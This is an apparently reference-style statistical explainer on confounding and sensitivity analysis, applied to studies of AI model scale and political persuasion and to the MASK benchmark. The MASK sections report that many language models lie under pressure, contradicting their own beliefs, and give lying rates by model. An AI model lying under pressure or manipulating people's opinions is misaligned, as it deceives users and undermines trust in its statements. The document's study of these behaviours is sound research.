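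Suppose the large models lie on 30% of prompts on average and the small ones on 20%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Then d is 1, the approximate risk ratio is 2.48 and the E-value is 4.40. Ding and VanderWeele's bound also applies directly to the ratio of two averages if the outcome cannot be negative. Here that ratio is 1.5, which gives an E-value of 2.37. The 2.37 refers to how much a confounder multiplies the average lying rate, and the 4.40 to how much more often it puts a model above some cut-off. For lying rates, the ratio of averages is easier to interpret and needs no approximation. For a score without a natural zero, such as the capability score in *Safetywashing*, a ratio has no meaning, so of the two methods only the conversion from d can be used.

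### E-values for cues within one model

Researchers have already calculated E-values for language models, though for a different kind of question. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to compare pairs of things, for example to say which of two rivers is longer. They tested how far the answers depended on superficial cues, such as which river the question mentioned first or which was more famous. For each cue, they divided the model's accuracy when the cue pointed to the right answer by its accuracy when the cue pointed to the wrong one.

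The order of the two names had the largest effect in every model. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, name order had a risk ratio of almost 2 and an E-value of 3.28. The E-values for fame and word associations were only about 1.1 to 1.6.

Each data point in this study is a model's answer to a question, and the researchers calculated every risk ratio within a single model, so the training recipe is constant and cannot confound the result. A confounder would have to be a property of the questions. Such a confounder is unlikely for the order of the names, because Lehmann and colleagues gave the model every pair in both orders. Name order therefore has the highest E-value even though it is the cue least likely to be confounded. The researchers also warn against comparing risk ratios across models, because the same gain in accuracy produces a larger ratio in a model with a lower starting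 accuracy.

### The dispute over E-values

The E-value spread quickly in medical research. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020), in *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, searched the literature up to the end of 2018 and found 87 papers with 516 E-values. Most of these papers did not conclude that confounding threatened their results, yet their E-values overlapped in size with those of the few that did.

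Some published judgments of robustness are hard to defend. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* gave four medical studies to four chatbots. One of the studies, on weight loss and back pain, had E-values between 1.32 and 1.92 but described its results as moderately robust to unmeasured confounding. Asked about the estimate with the E-value of 1.32, Claude answered that confounding was "highly likely" to explain it away, and the other three chatbots answered "possibly".

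In *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies*, Ioannidis, Tan and Blum (2019) warned that automatic E-values may give researchers an excuse not to think seriously about confounding. Sander Greenland also argued against the measure in a 2020 commentary. VanderWeele, Mathur and Ding (2019) defended the E-value in *Correcting Misinterpretations of the E-Value*, an editorial in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, where VanderWeele and Ding had introduced it.

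Critics are right that the E-value merely transforms the risk ratio. For large risk ratios it is close to twice the risk ratio minus 0.5, so smoking's E-value of 20.95 adds no information to its risk ratio of 10.73. The transformation can still help, because it expresses the association as the minimum strength a confounder would need to explain it away, which can be compared with the strength of known confounders. But that comparison requires knowledge from outside the formula. Without it, the E-value is no more informative than the risk ratio, though it looks more impressive because it is larger.

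The critics also object that the E-value doesn't account for how common the confounder is. The bias factor assumes the worst case, in which every exposed person has the confounder. In the invented study, suppose developers had used the recipe for only 10 of the large models and 2 of the small ones. The recipe would still be five times as common among large models and still multiply deception by six, but the expected risk ratio would be 2.3 instead of 3. With these counts, the recipe would have to multiply deception by eleven to explain a risk ratio of 3.

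Real confounders are usually far from the worst case. *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (2026) illustrates this with a later study by Hammond, which paired smokers with similar non-smokers. In 122 pairs, exactly one of the two men died of lung cancer. The paper points out that the conventional worst case is that all 122 of these men had the risk variant and none of their partners did. In reality, people with one copy of the variant differ in risk by about 30% from people with none. Ignoring prevalence therefore makes a finding look more fragile than it is. VanderWeele and Ding acknowledged in 2017 that a rare confounder would cause less bias, but they consider it a strength of the E-value that it needs no assumption about prevalence.

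Other critics find a high E-value too reassuring. Ioannidis and colleagues argue that dozens of unknown confounders may have a large combined effect even if each is weak. By this reference's calculation, ten independent confounders, each with a risk ratio of 1.5 for both exposure and outcome, could together produce a risk ratio of 3.2, which is more than the one observed in the study of forty models. Ding and VanderWeele's bound covers this case because it treats several confounders as one combined confounder, whose strength is much greater than 1.5. But a reader who looks for a single factor with a risk ratio of 5.45, and finds none, may wrongly dismiss confounding. This matters for AI because a training recipe consists of many separate choices about data, rewards and filtering, and a developer tends to apply them together.

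A high E-value also means little if the study left out an obvious confounder. In 1976, Cameron and Pauling reported that 100 terminal cancer patients who took vitamin C survived for about 210 days on average, compared with about 50 days for 1,000 similar patients. The ratio of the two averages gives an E-value of about 7.9 (this report's calculation). Cameron and Pauling matched the patients on age, sex and type of tumour, among other things, but not on the stage of the disease. A critic at the National Cancer Institute found evidence that doctors had declared the vitamin C patients terminally ill much earlier in the disease than the comparison patients. Randomised trials later found no effect on survival. VanderWeele and Ding warn that the same E-value is more convincing in a study that has already adjusted for the main confounders, and most cross-model correlations are not adjusted at all.

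VanderWeele and Mathur later pointed out how often papers without E-values ignore unmeasured confounding. Blum and colleagues had compared the papers with E-values to 69 others from the same journals, and 52 of those did not discuss it at all. This is a fair argument for requiring some sensitivity analysis, but it does not show that the E-value improves researchers' judgement. Ioannidis and colleagues would prefer that researchers use existing methods with carefully chosen assumptions, and examine how common and how strong the known confounders are.

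The two positions are compatible if researchers compare the E-value with a measured confounder. Faries, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Real Effect or Bias?*, made this comparison using simulated data for 1,000 patients with fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition. In the data, opioids had no effect on later pain compared with other drugs, but a hidden factor influenced both the choice of drug and the pain. A standard regression wrongly found that opioids reduced pain by a statistically significant amount. The E-values were 1.7 for the estimate and 1.2 for the confidence limit.

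In a separate patient registry, also simulated, severe pain at the start had a risk ratio of 3.1 with later pain. By this reference's calculation, a hidden factor linked just as strongly to later pain would need a risk ratio of only about 1.3 with the choice of drug to explain the estimate. Such a factor is easy to imagine, so the comparison is a good reason to doubt the finding. To make the same comparison for the forty models, a researcher would have to find a training choice that some developers have disclosed, then measure how much more common it is among large models and how much it changes the rate of deception.

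## Model scale and political persuasion

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports experiments on whether larger language models are better at changing people's political opinions. Because differences in post-training could confound the answer, the researchers gave ten of their models identical post-training.

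### The experiments

British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a language model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A model's persuasive effect is the difference, in percentage points, between these participants' final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The three studies covered 19 models and 707 issues, and 42,357 people took part a total of 76,977 times.

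Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned participants to models, so the effect of talking to any particular model is not confounded. The effect of scale can still be confounded, because model size was not randomly assigned. The data points for that effect are the 17 models that had no special training in persuasion, some of which appeared in more than one study. Recruiting more participants would make the estimate for each model more precise but would not remove confounding between models.

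The measure of scale was training compute. Each slope in the table is the gain in persuasion, in points, associated with a tenfold increase in compute.

| Models | Slope | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Ten with identical post-training | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Seven post-trained by their developers | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

Hackenburg and colleagues fitted the last two slopes together and found a difference of 1.39 points (0.11 to 2.72). Their July 2025 preprint reported the same three slopes but a difference of 1.41 points (0.13 to 2.76). In both versions, they name post-training as a possible confounder among the seven developer-trained models.

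### The omitted variable formula

The error that arises when a regression leaves out a confounder is omitted variable bias, the subject of Furia and Torkar's *Mitigating Omitted Variable Bias in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025). Its size follows from two quantities. Suppose that

outcome = constant + β × exposure + γ × hidden factor

and that the hidden factor rises by δ on average with each unit of exposure. One more unit of exposure then goes with a change of β from the exposure itself and γ × δ from the hidden factor. A regression without the hidden factor reports the sum, so

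bias = γ × δ

The bias is the effect of the hidden factor on the outcome, multiplied by how much that factor changes per unit of exposure.

The formula works in the two-lab example. Coming from lab B adds 20 points to a model's lying rate, and in a line fitted to the six models, the share from lab B rises by 0.257 per unit of size. Multiplying the two gives 5.1 points per unit of size, which is the whole slope. The earlier formula for standardised correlations describes the same bias, but the version in natural units can use an effect measured in an experiment.

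### How much post-training would have to improve

Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect of post-training on persuasiveness by comparing two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, which are thought to be equal in scale. The newer version was 3.50 points more persuasive, and they attribute the difference to post-training. "Better" post-training here means only post-training that makes a model more persuasive, and the newer version's claims were less accurate.

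If one unit of post-training quality is the gap between these two versions, γ is 3.50. For quality alone to produce the pooled slope of 1.59, it would have to rise by about 0.45 of that gap (1.59 / 3.50) with each tenfold increase in compute.

The result depends on which measured effect one uses. The 3.50-point gap includes conversations in which Hackenburg and colleagues had added their own persuasion training to both versions. The pooled slope excludes those conversations, and without them the gap is about 3.2 points. This gap is also among the largest post-training effects in the study, and a smaller effect makes the requirement harder to meet. The last column of the table was calculated for this reference.

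| Difference in post-training | Effect in points | Required rise per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|
| Newer against older GPT-4o, all conversations | 3.50 | 0.45 |
| Newer against older GPT-4o, as released | 3.18 | 0.50 |
| Developer's against uniform post-training, Qwen1.5-72B | 2.42 | 0.66 |
| Llama models with and without a persuasion reward model | 2.32 | 0.69 |

The third row compares two models built by Alibaba on the same base. The one with the uniform post-training had a persuasive effect of 6.26 points, and the one with Alibaba's own post-training had an effect of 8.68. For the fourth row, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which reply would persuade a participant most, and used it to select the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn.

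For commercial models in general, it is quite plausible that post-training improves by half a GPT-4o gap with each tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI produced the full gap in less than eight months without a known change in scale, so a developer that takes a year or two to increase its compute tenfold could easily make half as much progress in that time. If a study contained only commercial models released over several years, a slope of 1.59 would therefore be weak evidence that scale itself makes models more persuasive.

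Confounding by post-training is much less plausible for these 17 models, because ten of them had the same post-training. It could still bias the pooled slope, since the developer-trained models tend to be larger. By this reference's calculation, the share of developer-trained models rises by about 0.17 with each tenfold increase in compute within the studies. If a developer's post-training adds 2.42 points, as it did for Qwen1.5-72B, the bias is 0.17 × 2.42, or 0.41 points, which is about a quarter of the pooled slope. Post-training could explain the rest only if it also improved with scale among the seven developer-trained models, but their slope is the weakest of the three.

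### Fixing post-training by design

The ten uniformly trained models allow a more direct test. Hackenburg and colleagues trained seven base models from Alibaba's Qwen1.5 family and three from Meta's Llama 3 family on the same 100,000 general conversations. Post-training therefore does not change with compute, so δ and the bias are both zero, however strongly post-training affects persuasion. Unlike a sensitivity analysis, this test does not require anyone to measure the quality of post-training or guess how it varies.

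The slope was 1.83 among these ten models and 0.32 among the seven whose post-training varied. If differences in post-training had produced the pooled slope, there should have been no slope among the ten and the steepest slope among the seven. The results are therefore good evidence that these differences did not create the association between scale and persuasion.

Differences in post-training may have hidden the effect of scale among the developer-trained models. If the true effect is 1.83 points there too, the bias is 0.32 − 1.83 = −1.51 points. To produce that bias, post-training quality would have to fall by 0.43 of the GPT-4o gap with each tenfold increase in compute. This would be odd across the whole industry, since the developers with the most compute can also afford the most post-training, but one or two models can produce the pattern in a sample of seven. The newer GPT-4o had an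 effect of 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for xAI's Grok-3, which had an estimated 5.5 and 12 times its compute, respectively.

Scale may also actually matter less after heavy post-training. The reward model raised the smallest Llama model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as the older GPT-4o's. If good post-training helps small models more than large ones, the slope among developer-trained models would be weaker even without confounding. The uniform design cannot distinguish this from masking because it measures the effect of scale under only one fairly light form of post-training.

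A larger model may also learn more from the same 100,000 conversations. The design counts that gain as part of the effect of scale, which is correct if the question is what happens when a developer applies the same training to a larger model.

The choice of slope affects one of the study's main conclusions. Hackenburg and colleagues write that the 3.50-point gain from post-training exceeds the gain from even a hundredfold increase in compute. They base this on the pooled slope, which predicts 3.19 points. The slope from the uniformly trained models, which is the better estimate of the effect of scale, predicts 3.66. Both predictions assume that the linear trend continues far beyond the largest models in the study.

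### Only two families

The ten models come from only two families, and uniform post-training does not remove differences in their pretraining. The Llama models are larger on average and were trained on about four to six times as much text. If Llama's pretraining data also made its models more persuasive, the slope would partly reflect model family rather than size.

Larger models were more persuasive within both the Qwen1.5 and Llama 3 families, so the difference between the families cannot have produced the association between scale and persuasion. In the first study, the slope is 2.7 points within Qwen1.5 and 2.1 within Llama 3. In the second study, which retested the smallest and largest Llama models, the slope is 1.3. These slopes come from simple lines fitted for this reference to the published effects of individual models, with every model weighted equally, so they differ somewhat from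 the published slopes.

Omitting model family biased the slope downwards. With a common slope for both families, Llama models were 1.1 points less persuasive than Qwen models with equal compute. For instance, Llama 3 8B and Qwen1.5-32B had almost the same compute, but their effects were 5.2 and 7.4 points. The share of Llama models rises by 0.31 with each tenfold increase in compute, so the omitted variable formula gives a bias of −1.1 × 0.31, or about −0.35 points. This matches the regressions, in which the slope for the first study is 2.54 with family included and 2.20 without it.

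Two families are still a small basis for a general claim. Both consist of open models from around 2024, and the Llama slope is estimated from only three models. Developers may also have changed more than size within a family. Alibaba, for example, trained its three smallest models on 2.4 trillion tokens (pieces of words) and those with 7 to 32 billion parameters on 4 trillion. The compute measure accounts for the amount of text but not its quality.

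### Estimated compute and a narrow range

The slope of 0.32 is less secure because OpenAI and xAI do not disclose the compute used to train the closed models, so Hackenburg and colleagues relied on outside estimates. For GPT-4.5, they multiplied an estimate for GPT-4 by ten, based on remarks by people in the industry. Random errors in such estimates usually flatten a slope, which could make the effect of scale look weaker among developer-trained models.

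This reference tested how much one wrong compute estimate would matter. An unweighted regression on the developer-trained models, allowing for differences between the three studies, gives a slope of 0.52. When the compute of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or Grok-3 is multiplied or divided by three, one model at a time, the slope ranges from 0.28 to 0.71. One error of that size would therefore not bring the slope near 1.83, though several together might.

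The range of scale is a more serious problem. Compute varies by a factor of about 5,000 among the uniformly trained models, but by only about 360 among the developer-trained ones, and by 12 to 81 among those within a single study. A narrow range makes the estimated slope less precise. The interval for the developer-trained models has an upper end of 1.85, so it barely includes the uniform slope of 1.83.

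Two of the seven models also have a large influence on the result. Without the newer GPT-4o and Grok-3, the unweighted slope rises from 0.52 to 1.0. In the second study, all three developer-trained models came from OpenAI, and their slope was 1.4. Weakening a trend is not a valid reason to exclude a model, but a finding this sensitive to two models is weak evidence about developer-trained models in general.

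The developer-trained models are also among the largest, and persuasion may be levelling off at that scale regardless of post-training. Persuasion rose by 2.9 points per tenfold increase in compute from the smallest Llama model to the middle one, but by only 1.0 point from the middle one to the largest, although the uncertainty is wide. For the ten uniformly trained models, a flexible curve predicted left-out models better than a straight line by almost two standard errors. Hackenburg and colleagues kept the straight line because they did not consider this difference significant.

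The evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that scale makes models more persuasive than for the claim that post-training hides this effect among commercial models. The claim about scale relies on a trend within two model families over a wide range, while the claim about post-training relies on comparing two groups that also differ in scale, developer and quality of measurement.

### Evidence from other experiments

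An earlier experiment, reported in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), supports the idea that persuasiveness levels off as models grow. In it, 25,982 American adults gave their opinion on a policy issue, some after reading a message of 150 to 250 words by one of 24 language models. All the open models had received the same post-training. Persuasion rose by 1.26 points per unit of the natural logarithm of parameter count, or 2.9 points for a tenfold increase in size. The result held when the analysis included model family.

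However, the two commercial models in that experiment, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, were not significantly more persuasive than the much smaller Qwen1.5-7B. The association between size and persuasion may exist because small models often failed to write a coherent message for the assigned side. Adjusting for success at this task weakened the association. Task success is a plausible mediator, so this weakening is not evidence of confounding. It does suggest a ceiling on persuasion gains from scale, because the two commercial models already had perfect scores on the task.

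The experiment shares its lead authors and some of its models with the later one, so it is not an independent replication. No study from 2026 appears to have repeated the regression of persuasion on compute. The closest follow-up, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), tested seven newer commercial models on 19,145 people recruited online, using two American policy issues. It compared the models with each other and with campaign advertisements, but did not relate persuasion to compute.

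In both experiments, Anthropic's Claude model was the most persuasive overall and xAI's Grok 4 was generally the least. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of participants on its side by 18.7 points and Grok 4 by 11.8. Grok-3 had also been less persuasive than its estimated compute would suggest. These results are consistent with developers having a lasting influence on persuasiveness, which could come partly from post-training, but a ranking of four developers cannot separate post-training from scale or pretraining data.

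Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models more persuasive. Their evidence is that the new models outperformed campaign advertisements, while an older model in a similar experiment had not. But newer models also differ from older ones in post-training, and the two versions of GPT-4o show how much persuasiveness can change when scale stays the same.

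The ranking also depends on the instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues had found that telling models to use facts and evidence made them more persuasive on average, but Chen and colleagues found no overall benefit from the same instruction. The instruction raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 points and lowered that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0, reversing their order. A slope across commercial models could change in the same way if the instructions suit some developers' post-training better than others'. Giving every model the same prompt does not remove this problem, because each model's training determines how it responds.

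## Training compute and lying under pressure

The persuasion study gave ten of its models the same post-training, a safeguard that most cross-model findings lack. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), for example, reports that across 27 language models, those with more training compute tended to lie more often when a prompt put them under pressure. Compute had a Spearman correlation of −0.599 with honesty, while its correlation with factual accuracy was 0.873. Differences between the developers' training recipes could confound the correlation with honesty.

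### How MASK counts lies

A false answer may only reflect ignorance, so MASK counts an answer as a lie if it contradicts the answer the same model gives when nothing pushes it to be dishonest. Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a value to fill in, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. A human-written pressure prompt describes a realistic situation in which a false value would serve some goal, and other prompts ask about the same proposition neutrally.

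The researchers put the neutral question to the model three times. For yes-or-no propositions they also asked two questions about related details. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief, and if they conflict, the model has no belief about the proposition. Some pressure prompts supply the relevant fact themselves, so these need no separate questions. A second language model then reads the answers and extracts the value that each one asserts, and a program compares the value given under pressure with the belief. There are three possible results:

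- **Honest:** the two values match.
- **Lie:** the two values differ.
- **Neither:** the model evaded the question under pressure or had no consistent belief.

The honesty score is 1 − P(lie), so a result of "neither" raises it as much as an honest answer does.

Ren and colleagues checked the procedure by labelling 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic ones in 86.4% of them. They also asked GPT-4o, after the pressure had ended, whether its earlier answer had been a lie. Its replies matched the automatic labels in 83.6% of the clear cases.

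Grok 2 lied most often, in 63.0% of the examples. The rate was 53.5% for DeepSeek-V3, 44.5% for GPT-4o and 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models, had the lowest rate, 13.1%.

The 27 models in the correlation come from the GPT, Llama, Qwen, Claude and DeepSeek families. Ren and colleagues write that higher honesty scores probably result from "design decisions and fine-tuning" rather than scale alone. Their explanation makes the training recipe a possible hidden factor in the correlation.

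### Omitted variable bias without units

The formula for omitted variable bias in natural units, bias = γ × δ, was useful for persuasion because an experiment had measured the effect of post-training in percentage points. A training recipe as a whole has no natural unit. If a researcher doubles the scale on which a hidden factor is measured, γ halves and δ doubles, so neither number says how strong the factor is. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, solve this by expressing both as shares of variance:

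- R²_E is the share of the variance in the exposure that the hidden factor explains.
- R²_O is the share of the variance in the outcome that the hidden factor explains, out of the part that the exposure leaves unexplained.

If the regression includes measured confounders, both shares refer to the variance that remains after accounting for them and are called partial R². The MASK correlation is not adjusted for any measured confounders.

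To rewrite the formula, recall that δ is the slope of the hidden factor on the exposure. A slope is a correlation multiplied by a ratio of standard deviations (sd), so

δ = R_E × sd(factor) / sd(exposure)

The effect γ is also a slope, but it uses only the parts of the outcome and the factor that the exposure does not explain:

γ = R_O × sd(rest of outcome) / sd(rest of factor)

The rest of the factor has a standard deviation of sd(factor) × √(1 − R²_E). When γ and δ are multiplied, sd(factor) cancels, and with it the arbitrary unit:

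|bias| = √(R²_O × R²_E / (1 − R²_E)) × sd(rest of outcome) / sd(exposure)

The estimated slope can take the same form. If r is the size of the correlation between exposure and outcome, the slope is r × sd(outcome) / sd(exposure), and the rest of the outcome has a standard deviation of sd(outcome) × √(1 − r²). The slope is therefore

f × sd(rest of outcome) / sd(exposure), with f = r / √(1 − r²)

The hidden factor explains away the whole estimate when the bias is as large as the slope, which happens when

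R²_O × R²_E / (1 − R²_E) = f²

In this condition, R²_O is at most 1, but R²_E / (1 − R²_E) grows without limit as R²_E approaches 1. A factor that almost duplicates compute can therefore explain away the correlation even if it is only weakly related to honesty, because it leaves so little of the variation in compute unexplained.

The condition does not depend on the number of models, so testing more of them would not make a correlation of the same size less vulnerable to confounding.

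### The robustness value

Cinelli and Hazlett summarise the condition in one number, the robustness value (RV). It is the share that a hidden factor needs to explain of both the exposure and the rest of the outcome to bring the estimate to zero. Setting R²_O and R²_E both equal to RV gives RV² / (1 − RV) = f², a quadratic equation whose positive solution is

RV = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

The MASK thresholds below are this reference's own calculations. They again treat ranks as ordinary values, so the slope of a line fitted to the ranks equals Spearman's coefficient.

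With r = 0.599, r² is 0.36, f² is 0.56 and the robustness value is 0.52. To account for the whole correlation, a hidden factor would have to explain 52% of the variance in compute and 52% of the variance in honesty that compute leaves unexplained. The correlation between compute and accuracy is much more robust, with a value of 0.80.

By the earlier formula for correlations, the factor would have to correlate at 0.77 with both compute and honesty, and so explain 60% of the variance in each. This is consistent with the robustness value, which counts only the variance in honesty that compute doesn't explain. A factor that just reaches the robustness value would correlate at 0.72 with compute and 0.83 with honesty.

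A weaker factor could make the estimate statistically insignificant. To calculate how much weaker, Cinelli and Hazlett subtract from f the critical value of the t-test divided by the square root of its degrees of freedom. For 27 models this is 2.06 / √24, or 0.42, which reduces f from 0.75 to 0.33. The same formula then gives 0.28, so a factor that explained 28% of both would be enough to make the estimate insignificant at the 5% level.

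That figure assumes 27 independent models. If they carried only as much information as 15 independent models because some belong to the same family, the threshold would fall from 28% to 11%. Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett's tutorial for *sensemakr*, the software that performs these calculations, describes resampling whole groups as an alternative. That method has no simple formula for the threshold, so a computer has to search for it.

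An extreme scenario is useful when nobody knows how strongly the hidden factor affects the outcome. Suppose the factor explains all the variance in honesty that compute does not. Then R²_O is 1, and the condition reduces to R²_E = r². Even this factor would have to explain 36% of the variance in compute to meet the condition.

Like the bias factor for risk ratios, the thresholds apply to several hidden factors acting together, because a regression can combine them into one weighted sum. That sum explains as much of the outcome as the whole group does, and no more of the exposure, so the formula can only overstate the bias.

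The calculation has to use one data point per model. A regression on all of the individual answers, about 40,000 data points, would give much the same slope but a misleading robustness value. Strezhnev (2026) shows in *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* that this happens because all answers from one model share the same compute, so a confounder can only involve differences between models. It cannot explain why a model lies in response to one prompt and not another, yet a regression on answers includes that variation in the outcome. In MASK, differences between models account for only about 5% of the variance in whether an answer is a lie. The robustness value would therefore drop to roughly 13%, making the finding look far more fragile than it is.

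### Reading a contour plot

The robustness value describes only hidden factors that are as strongly related to the exposure as to the outcome. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore recommend a contour plot. The horizontal axis shows how much of the variation in the exposure a hidden factor explains, and the vertical axis shows how much of the remaining variation in the outcome it explains. Each point represents a possible factor, and each contour line connects factors that would give the same estimate after adjustment.

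For MASK, the map starts at −0.60 in the bottom left corner, where the hidden factor explains nothing. The estimate moves towards zero as one goes up or to the right. These are some points on the map:

| Share of compute explained | Share of the rest of honesty explained | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | −0.60 |
| 10% | 10% | −0.51 |
| 30% | 30% | −0.31 |
| 36% | 100% | 0 |
| 52% | 52% | 0 |
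| 70% | 24% | 0 |
| 60% | 60% | +0.16 |

The contour line for zero begins at the top edge of the map, where the factor explains all the remaining variance in honesty and 36% of the variance in compute. It falls steeply to the right and crosses the diagonal at the robustness value. Beyond this line the adjusted estimate is positive, so larger models would be more honest. A second line, closer to the corner, marks where the estimate stops being statistically significant.

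The map assumes that adjusting for the factor would weaken the finding. If the factor instead masked part of the effect, the true effect of scale would be more negative than −0.60.

### What the developer explains

Cinelli and Hazlett set no threshold for a high enough robustness value, because the answer depends on what is known about the likely confounders. They write that it would be hard to claim that a value of 15% is good news in a poorly controlled regression. The value of 52% therefore has to be compared with a measured variable, and the developer is the obvious choice.

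The published data can be used to calculate the developer's share of the variance in lying rates, but not in compute, because Ren and colleagues plot each model's compute without listing it. Across the 30 models from the five developers in the full results, the developer accounts for 40% of the variance in lying rates by this reference's calculation, compared with about 14% on average if the rates were assigned to developers at random. The 40% is a share of all the variance in lying, so it only approximates R²_O.

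Another possible yardstick is how much a model prefers honesty. Ren and colleagues had models choose between outcomes such as returning a lost wallet and falsifying a financial report, and used the choices to estimate how much more each model valued honest outcomes than dishonest ones. This preference correlated with lying at −0.52, which corresponds to 27% of the variance. The preference could come from the training recipe, but it could also be a mediator if scale itself changes what models prefer.

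Other experiments show that honesty can change a lot while training compute stays the same. One method is activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal activations while it answers. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that steering raised the honesty score of Llama 3.3 70B from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%. That 28-point gain is more than half the 50-point gap between the most and least honest models in MASK. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B from 20.8 to 38.0. Their scores appear to count only explicitly honest answers, since the starting score is close to the 18.8% of such answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave in MASK. Even a system prompt asking for honesty added 12 points for Llama 2 7B.

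A hidden factor with a strong effect on honesty is therefore plausible, but to explain the correlation it must also be closely related to compute, and in the right direction. The differences between developers in MASK do not clearly fit this pattern. DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models lied in 43% to 54% of cases, while Anthropic's two models, which had the highest accuracy, lied in only 27% and 33%.

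The open models can be tested more directly because their names include their size. Nineteen of them belong to four series: Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and 3.2 (taken together), Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5. In a line fitted to all 19 for this reference, the lying rate rises by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. The slope is about 10 points when each series is given its own starting level, so differences between the series did not create the trend among these models.

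This is better evidence against confounding by the developer than the robustness value is, but a developer may post-train its largest models differently from its smallest. The trend may also stop before the largest models. Llama 3.1 405B lied in 28.0% of cases, compared with 43.5% for the 70B model. The largest Qwen1.5 model lied in 35.6% of cases, compared with 47.8% for the next largest.

### Newer models

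The models in the paper date from early 2025 or before, and no study appears to have checked the correlation with compute on newer ones. Few developers have published MASK results for their later models, as the blog post *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* pointed out.

Scale Labs, one of the two organisations behind *MASK*, extends the comparison slightly with a leaderboard based on 500 private examples. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.3% for honesty and Claude Opus 4 scored 87.9%. GPT-4.5 scored 56.9%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 55.9% and DeepSeek's V3 model of March 2025 44.5%. All of these models are large, so the gaps of 30 to 50 points between the Claude models and the others are hard to attribute to compute.

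Reasoning may account for some of the difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.3% without reasoning and 82.1% with it, and *Think Before You Lie* (2026) also reports that reasoning makes models more honest. But OpenAI's o3-mini scored 49.7% at low reasoning effort and 46.8% at high effort, a difference within the margin of error. How much reasoning helps may depend on how a model is trained.

*Lies We Can See* (2026) uses skill at deception as the exposure instead of compute. The researchers ran MASK on 12 models that process images and text, and compared the results with how often each model won as the impostor in a social deduction game. The correlation between honesty and winning was −0.163 (p = 0.612). With only 12 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.67 to 0.45 by this reference's calculation, so the result is compatible with a strong relationship or none.

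### Models without a stable belief

MASK has a problem that sensitivity analysis for confounding cannot detect. A model that gives inconsistent answers to the neutral questions has no belief to contradict, so it cannot lie. Small models have less factual knowledge and answer less consistently, which alone could make them look more honest. Ren and colleagues found that consistent beliefs become more common with scale. Scale Labs also warns that the honesty score rises for models whose beliefs are unclear.

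The full results for the seven Qwen2.5 models, given as rates in the table, show how much this matters. The last column, calculated for this reference, leaves out cases that were neither honest nor lies.

| Parameters | Honest | Lie | Neither | Lies among definite answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 15.9% | 15.4% | 68.7% | 49% |
| 1.5 billion | 25.7% | 26.9% | 47.4% | 51% |
| 3 billion | 30.7% | 33.8% | 35.5% | 52% |
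| 7 billion | 28.9% | 39.0% | 32.1% | 57% |
| 14 billion | 26.5% | 47.7% | 25.8% | 64% |
| 32 billion | 28.7% | 43.9% | 27.4% | 60% |
| 72 billion | 23.2% | 49.2% | 27.6% | 68% |

Lies and honest answers both roughly double from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters because the larger models give more answers that MASK can classify. The proportion of lies among those answers hardly changes. From 3 to 72 billion parameters, lies become more common and honest answers rarer, which the scoring problem cannot explain. If the largest model had lied in only 49% of its definite answers, like the smallest, its lying rate would have been about 36% instead of 49%. The scoring problem therefore accounts for much of the trend in this series, but not all of it. Across the four series of open models, lies as a share of definite answers rise by about 5.5 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size.

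This correction is imperfect because the "neither" column combines cases where the model had no belief with cases where it had one but evaded the question. A model deserves some credit for evading instead of lying. Llama 3.1 405B falls into this column in 50.4% of cases. It answered 72.1% of the neutral questions accurately, so a lack of beliefs can explain at most 28 of those 50 points, and the rest must be evasion.

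Post-training can also change how often a model gives a definite answer. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model that Alibaba built on Qwen2.5 32B, lied in 25.2% of cases, compared with 43.9% for the ordinary version. It was also explicitly honest less often (20.3% against 28.7%), so most of its apparent advantage comes from answers that were neither lies nor explicitly honest.

Ren and colleagues repeated their analysis without the cases in which a model had no belief. The correlation with compute stayed negative but weakened. They also tried a stricter measure, which counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts at the same prompt. When they used this measure and again excluded the cases of no belief, the correlation disappeared.

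The stricter measure may be biased in the opposite direction, because a model that answers erratically has ten chances to contradict itself. Under this measure, the smallest Qwen2.5 model's lying rate rises from 15.4% to 41.1%, while the largest model's rises only from 49.2% to 61.9%.

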